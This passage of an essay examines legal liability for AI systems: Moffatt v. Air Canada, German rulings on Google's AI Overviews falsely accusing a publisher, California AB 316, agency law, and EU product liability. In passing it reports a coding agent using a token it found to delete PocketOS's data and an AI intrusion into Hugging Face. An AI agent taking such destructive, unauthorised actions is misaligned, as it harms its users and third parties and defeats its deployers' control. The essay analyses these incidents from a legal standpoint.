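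Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, and asked for 880 Canadian dollars, according to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada's 'remarkable' denial of liability regarding misinformation*. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal, as quoted in Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), took this to mean that the airline regarded its chatbot as "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and Air Canada was responsible for everything there, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

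The link didn't help the airline either. The tribunal held that customers needn't check one part of a website against another, and awarded Moffatt $812.02, according to Mondaq's *It Was My Chatbot, Not Me*.

The airline's argument would have been weak even if the chatbot had been a person. Employers are normally liable for what their staff tell customers at work, so the argument required the chatbot to be more independent than an employee. Air Canada may not have meant to claim this. The phrase "separate legal entity" is the tribunal's, and Lenczner Slaght (2024), a law firm, notes that the airline was represented by an employee who may not have been a lawyer.

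The tribunal seems to have received no evidence about how the chatbot worked. *A Word of Caution*, by the law firm McMillan, points out that the decision doesn't make clear whether the chatbot used AI at all. The wrong answer might have come from a script that someone at the airline had written years earlier. The tribunal's reasoning would apply equally to a language model, but the case is poor evidence of how courts will treat a system that makes up an answer nobody wrote.

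### Claims that no website had made

A court in Munich dealt with answers of that kind in 2026. In January, Google showed two "AI Overviews" in response to searches for the name of a local publishing house and the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. These are summaries that a language model writes from the search results and Google shows with the usual links. Both began with "Yes". Between them, they accused the publisher of luring customers into subscription traps, billing them for services on the basis of phone calls that never took place, and often changing its name to avoid being traced.

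The software had confused the publisher with other companies. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* explains that the first source the software listed, a law firm's article, didn't mention the publisher. On 28 May, the regional court, LG München I (2026), ordered Google to stop making most of these claims about the publisher and a subsidiary, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The news came out in June, and DPA's *German court finds Google liable for false AI answers in landmark case* (2026) dates the ruling to 12 June.

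German courts had been lenient with search engines, requiring a company that only lists other people's pages to act only after someone alerts it to an obvious violation. But a company is directly liable for its own statements, and a person harmed by them can get an order to stop without proving fault. The Munich court treated the summaries as Google's own statements because they were newly worded answers containing claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google had introduced the AI, and only Google could influence its algorithms.

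Google replied that sensible users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court compared the summary to a newspaper's front page. A paper is liable for a false headline even if the article inside corrects it, because many people read only the headline. The court also noted that this defence weakens the case for the product, since a summary is much less useful if people have to read every source.

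The publishers could not sue the websites either, because the websites had never made the claims. If Google had to remove only obvious violations, the publishers would have had no remedy for a false claim that took some investigation to disprove.

The summary was therefore Google's own because of the details that the software had added. American copyright law treats such details differently. In the U.S. Copyright Office's view, Midjourney's additions to Jason Allen's picture have no human author, so nobody owns them. The two positions are compatible because copyright is a reward for creating a detail, while the German rule concerns who can stop a false statement from reappearing.

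The court drew a similar distinction when it considered free speech. It gave Google's right to express opinions less weight because an algorithm produced the summary, which didn't express anyone's conviction. A company can be responsible for a brochure that none of its staff has read, but it would be odd to protect the brochure as a sincere belief. The summary can likewise be Google's statement for one purpose and nobody's opinion for another, although this may seem unfair.

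### How far the Munich ruling goes

The ruling is preliminary and concerns only an order to stop, so it doesn't decide whether Google owes the publishers compensation, which would normally require fault. It also doesn't settle whether Google has to check a summary before anyone complains. The publishers had complained on 2 February, first by letter and email and then through Google's online form, and Google asked for more information three weeks later. Google said it would appeal, according to Security Management.

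Other German courts have considered the same problem. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, lists decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm and finds that they "keep arriving at the same place". The Hamm case can go to the Federal Court of Justice, whose view would carry much more weight than Munich's. But his list omits a Berlin decision that came four days after the Munich one and reached the opposite conclusion.

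In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume company relied on trademark and competition law to challenge AI-generated search summaries about imitations of its scents. According to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the court held that users understand such summaries as drawn from other websites and that the search company only provides the technical framework. The court refused to treat the summaries as the search company's own commercial communication.

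The courts may have disagreed partly because the claims were of different kinds, since a company can spread a false accusation without advertising anything. But the Berlin court also assumed that readers take a summary as a digest of other people's pages, while the Munich court assumed they take it as an answer from Google. A survey of what readers believe could help settle which assumption is right.

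### The excuse that California ruled out

In California, companies can no longer use the argument that the tribunal heard in Air Canada's defence. Assembly Bill 316 (Civil Code section 1714.46), in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". They may still dispute causation or foreseeability and present evidence that someone else was at fault.

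Suppose a car rental firm sued PocketOS in California because a coding agent had deleted its bookings. PocketOS used the agent, so it couldn't defend itself by saying that the agent deleted the data on its own. It could still argue:

- **Causation:** the firm would have lost the same customers anyway.
- **Foreseeability:** nobody could have expected the agent to find that token and use it to delete a volume.
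- **Others' fault:** Railway had left the delay on deletions off the route that programs use.

Railway might be outside the rule. Its chief executive blamed a "rogue customer AI", which Railway arguably hadn't developed, modified or used. If so, Railway could still argue in court that the AI did it, though this wouldn't explain why the delay was missing.

The Californian rule bars a company from arguing that "the AI did this by itself", but it still allows the argument that "nobody could have known that the AI would do this", even though both may rest on the same evidence. The first argument treats the AI as a person whose free choice comes between the company and the harm. When Jones gets Smith to shoot Clifford, courts sometimes hold that Smith's free choice breaks the chain of causes between Jones and the death. The rule stops a company from saying the same of its software. It doesn't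 make the company pay for harm that nobody could have foreseen, though another rule might.

The law firm Baker Botts calls the rule "narrow but targeted". The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* notes that Californians were already liable for harm caused by their own lack of ordinary care. Anyone who sues on that ground still has to prove the claim. The state's federation of labour unions supported the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it.

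It may matter most in front of a jury. AB 316 bars a company from using the defence that the AI did it, but jurors can still shift the AI's share of the fault to the user or the victim, as many participants did in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues.

### Instruments and electronic agents

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act had already dealt with a simpler version of the problem in American contract law. Under the Act, the traveller may owe the price of her ticket to Rome. The official comment of 1999 calls an "electronic agent" a tool and makes its user responsible for the results, because a tool has "no independent volition of its own". The drafters also foresaw programs that would learn from experience and act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left the courts to adapt the definition if that happened.

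In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else and under that person's control. According to the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential 2006 summary of American law, a computer program can't be an agent because it isn't a person. The Restatement treats it as an instrument of whoever uses it, even if it malfunctions in a way that neither its designer nor its user expected. So an AI agent isn't an agent in this sense, however many steps it fills in.

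Schneier (2026) argues in *AI and Liability* that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. He reasons that a company would be liable if it hired people to write its summaries, and shouldn't escape liability by using software instead. His approach and the Restatement's would usually make the same party liable, but the results could differ when the software goes further than its user wanted.

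If the traveller tells a human agent to spend no more than €100 and he books a seat for €400, he has acted without authority. She has to pay only if she had given the airline reason to think he had authority, or if she accepts the booking afterwards. If an app makes the same booking and the app is an instrument, authority is irrelevant. The purchase is hers, as if she had typed the wrong number, and she has to rely on the rules about mistakes. Treating software as a legal agent could therefore give its user another way to avoid liability. Air Canada could have argued that its chatbot had no authority to promise discounts, though this would probably have failed because the airline had put the chatbot there to answer customers' questions.

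The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to ask whether the deployer authorised what the software did, according to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026). The article mentions a discrimination case against Workday, whose software screens job applicants. A court let the claims proceed on the theory that the screening tool worked as an agent of the employers. That made Workday, though not the software itself, a possible defendant alongside the employers.

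### Risky agents without intentions

In contract cases, courts mostly look at what people say and do, so they can decide without knowing what anyone intended. Other areas of law depend on intention, including much of criminal law and the law on free speech. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that today's AI systems don't have intentions the way humans do. If liability requires intention, people could escape it by having software do what would be unlawful if they did it themselves.

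Ayres and Balkin's solution is to use objective standards. The law can compare conduct with what a reasonable person would have done, or treat people as intending what they could foresee, without finding out what was in anyone's mind. In their summary, they add that the standards apply to the people and companies that design, deploy and use AI programs, who are the responsible actors, rather than to the programs themselves.

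Suppose a company has a model write profiles of politicians, and one profile includes an invented conviction for fraud. In the United States, a politician who sues for defamation generally has to show that the defendant knew the statement was false or had serious doubts about it. Nobody at the company read the profile, and it is doubtful that the model knew anything. Under an objective standard, a court could instead ask whether the company took reasonable steps to prevent or catch such inventions.

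This proposal is attractive partly because it would still work if Ayres and Balkin were wrong about AI. Philosophers disagree over whether language models have intentions, but a company that published an invented criminal conviction without checking would be careless either way. German courts already use an objective test to decide what a statement means. The Munich judges asked how a reasonable reader would understand Google's summary, whatever the speaker had meant, so they didn't need to decide whether Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right that a model's outputs have no literal meaning.

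Objective standards are harder to defend in criminal law, where the need to prove intent protects people from going to prison for honest mistakes. Hacking law's requirement of intentional access would lose much of its point if courts treated a company's carelessness as intent.

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, go further than Ayres and Balkin. They would let courts use a list of factors to treat some of an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes. This has the same problem as Mukherjee and Chang's framework, because a system may have an aim that its maker never had. But Gervais and Nay also usefully distinguish status, which is whether something is a legal person, from attribution, which is how the law assigns intent and responsibility. They write, in a passage Jones Walker quotes, that attribution "can operate without status".

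### Defective products and unintended actions

Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can be liable even if it was careful. The directive applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and courts have to consider how any ability to keep learning affects its safety. A manufacturer also remains liable for defects caused by its own later updates.

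This would help the cyclist whom a self-driving car hit while avoiding a mattress. He would have to show that a car that swerves into someone who has been in view for several seconds is less safe than people are entitled to expect, but not that the company had tested its update carelessly. The company might still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time.

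The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, damaged reputations or the loss of data used for business. So it would not have helped Moffatt, the Munich publishers or PocketOS, even though software misled Moffatt, defamed the publishers and deleted PocketOS's data.

American politicians are still arguing about what to add to existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best way to guarantee safety is to make creators "liable for what they build and generate". The law professor Gabriel Weil warned that an AI agent might do something criminal by human standards with no one liable under current law. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports both remarks and a draft bill from Representative Lori Trahan that would make developers pay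 for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Its liability rule fits the intrusion into Hugging Face better than the hacking law does, because Hugging Face was a third party and a hacking charge is difficult when no human intended the intrusion. Even if Congress passed the bill, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

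### Liability without deciding who acted

None of these rules requires a court to decide whether the software acted:

| Rule | Who may have to answer | What matters |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent misrepresentation, as in Moffatt's case | The company that put the chatbot on its website | Whether the company took reasonable care and the customer reasonably relied on the answer |
| The Munich court's rule | The company that offers the summary | Whether the unlawful statement is the company's own |
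| AB 316 | Whoever developed, modified or used the AI | Whatever the ordinary claim requires |
| Electronic agents | Whoever uses the program | Whether the programs' dealings amount to a contract |
| EU product liability | Mainly the manufacturer | Whether a defect caused the damage |

AB 316 leaves open the possibility that an AI system can cause harm autonomously, but stops a defendant from using that as a defence. People could apply the rule in the same way whether they think the PocketOS agent chose to delete the database or was an elaborate faulty script. Similarly, Ferguson's view that companies can't blame their AI agents doesn't depend on his claim that the agents are tools.

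The Restatement calls a program an instrument and the Ninth Circuit uses the word "tool", but both terms mean only that the program isn't a legal person.

### Paying for what one couldn't control

These rules can make someone pay for harm they had little control over. Suppose a baker rents a chatbot for her website, and it promises a customer a free wedding cake. She didn't train the model, can't inspect it and may not know that the supplier updated it the night before. Matthias argued that it is unfair to blame people for what they couldn't control, and making her pay may seem just as unfair.

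But making someone pay isn't the same as blaming them. If the customer has already cancelled another order because of the chatbot's promise, somebody has to bear that loss. The customer had even less control over the chatbot than the baker did, and the baker chose to use it and expected to profit. That is a good reason for the baker to pay, but it doesn't fill a responsibility gap, because she may not deserve blame.

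The usual reply to the objection is about incentives. If a chatbot saves an airline $50,000 a month in wages but its wrong answers cost customers $70,000, the airline will keep it as long as the customers bear that cost, even though the airline and its customers are together $20,000 worse off. If the airline has to pay, it will improve the chatbot or go back to human staff. Schneier similarly asks why companies would hire people if AI were cheaper and excused them from every mistake.

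He estimates that Google's summaries could contain 16,000 errors a second, based on an error rate of about 10 per cent and more than five trillion searches a year. He assumes that every search produces a summary, so his estimate is too high if some don't. But even a hundredth of his figure would be nearly 14 million errors a day, and Google is in a much better position to reduce them than the people described in the summaries.

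If Google pays for every false warning about a company and earns little from a true one, it may stop giving warnings, including those that would have protected someone from a scam. Grünecker raises a similar worry about overly restrictive moderation. A rule that applies only after a complaint would reduce this problem, but it would leave some false accusations online for longer.

The argument also depends on whether the person who pays can reduce the risk. The baker can switch the chatbot off, limit what it may offer or choose another supplier, but she can't make the model more accurate. She could try to recover the money from the supplier, and their contract may determine who pays in the end. Frankfurt Kurnit points out that such a contract doesn't bind the customer, who can still claim from the baker.

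Insurance can make the remaining risk bearable. If each year one shop in a thousand faces a $500,000 claim, the average annual cost is $500 per shop, and an insurer can charge each shop somewhat more than that. The insurer can also demand precautions, such as a limit on what a chatbot may promise. But if careful and careless shops pay the same premium, insurance weakens the incentive to be careful, which was supposed to justify liability. Thousands of shops may also use the same model, so one bad update could produce thousands of claims in the same week. Insurers find that much harder to cover than unrelated accidents. This is a reason to place more of the cost on the developer, which can test the update first.
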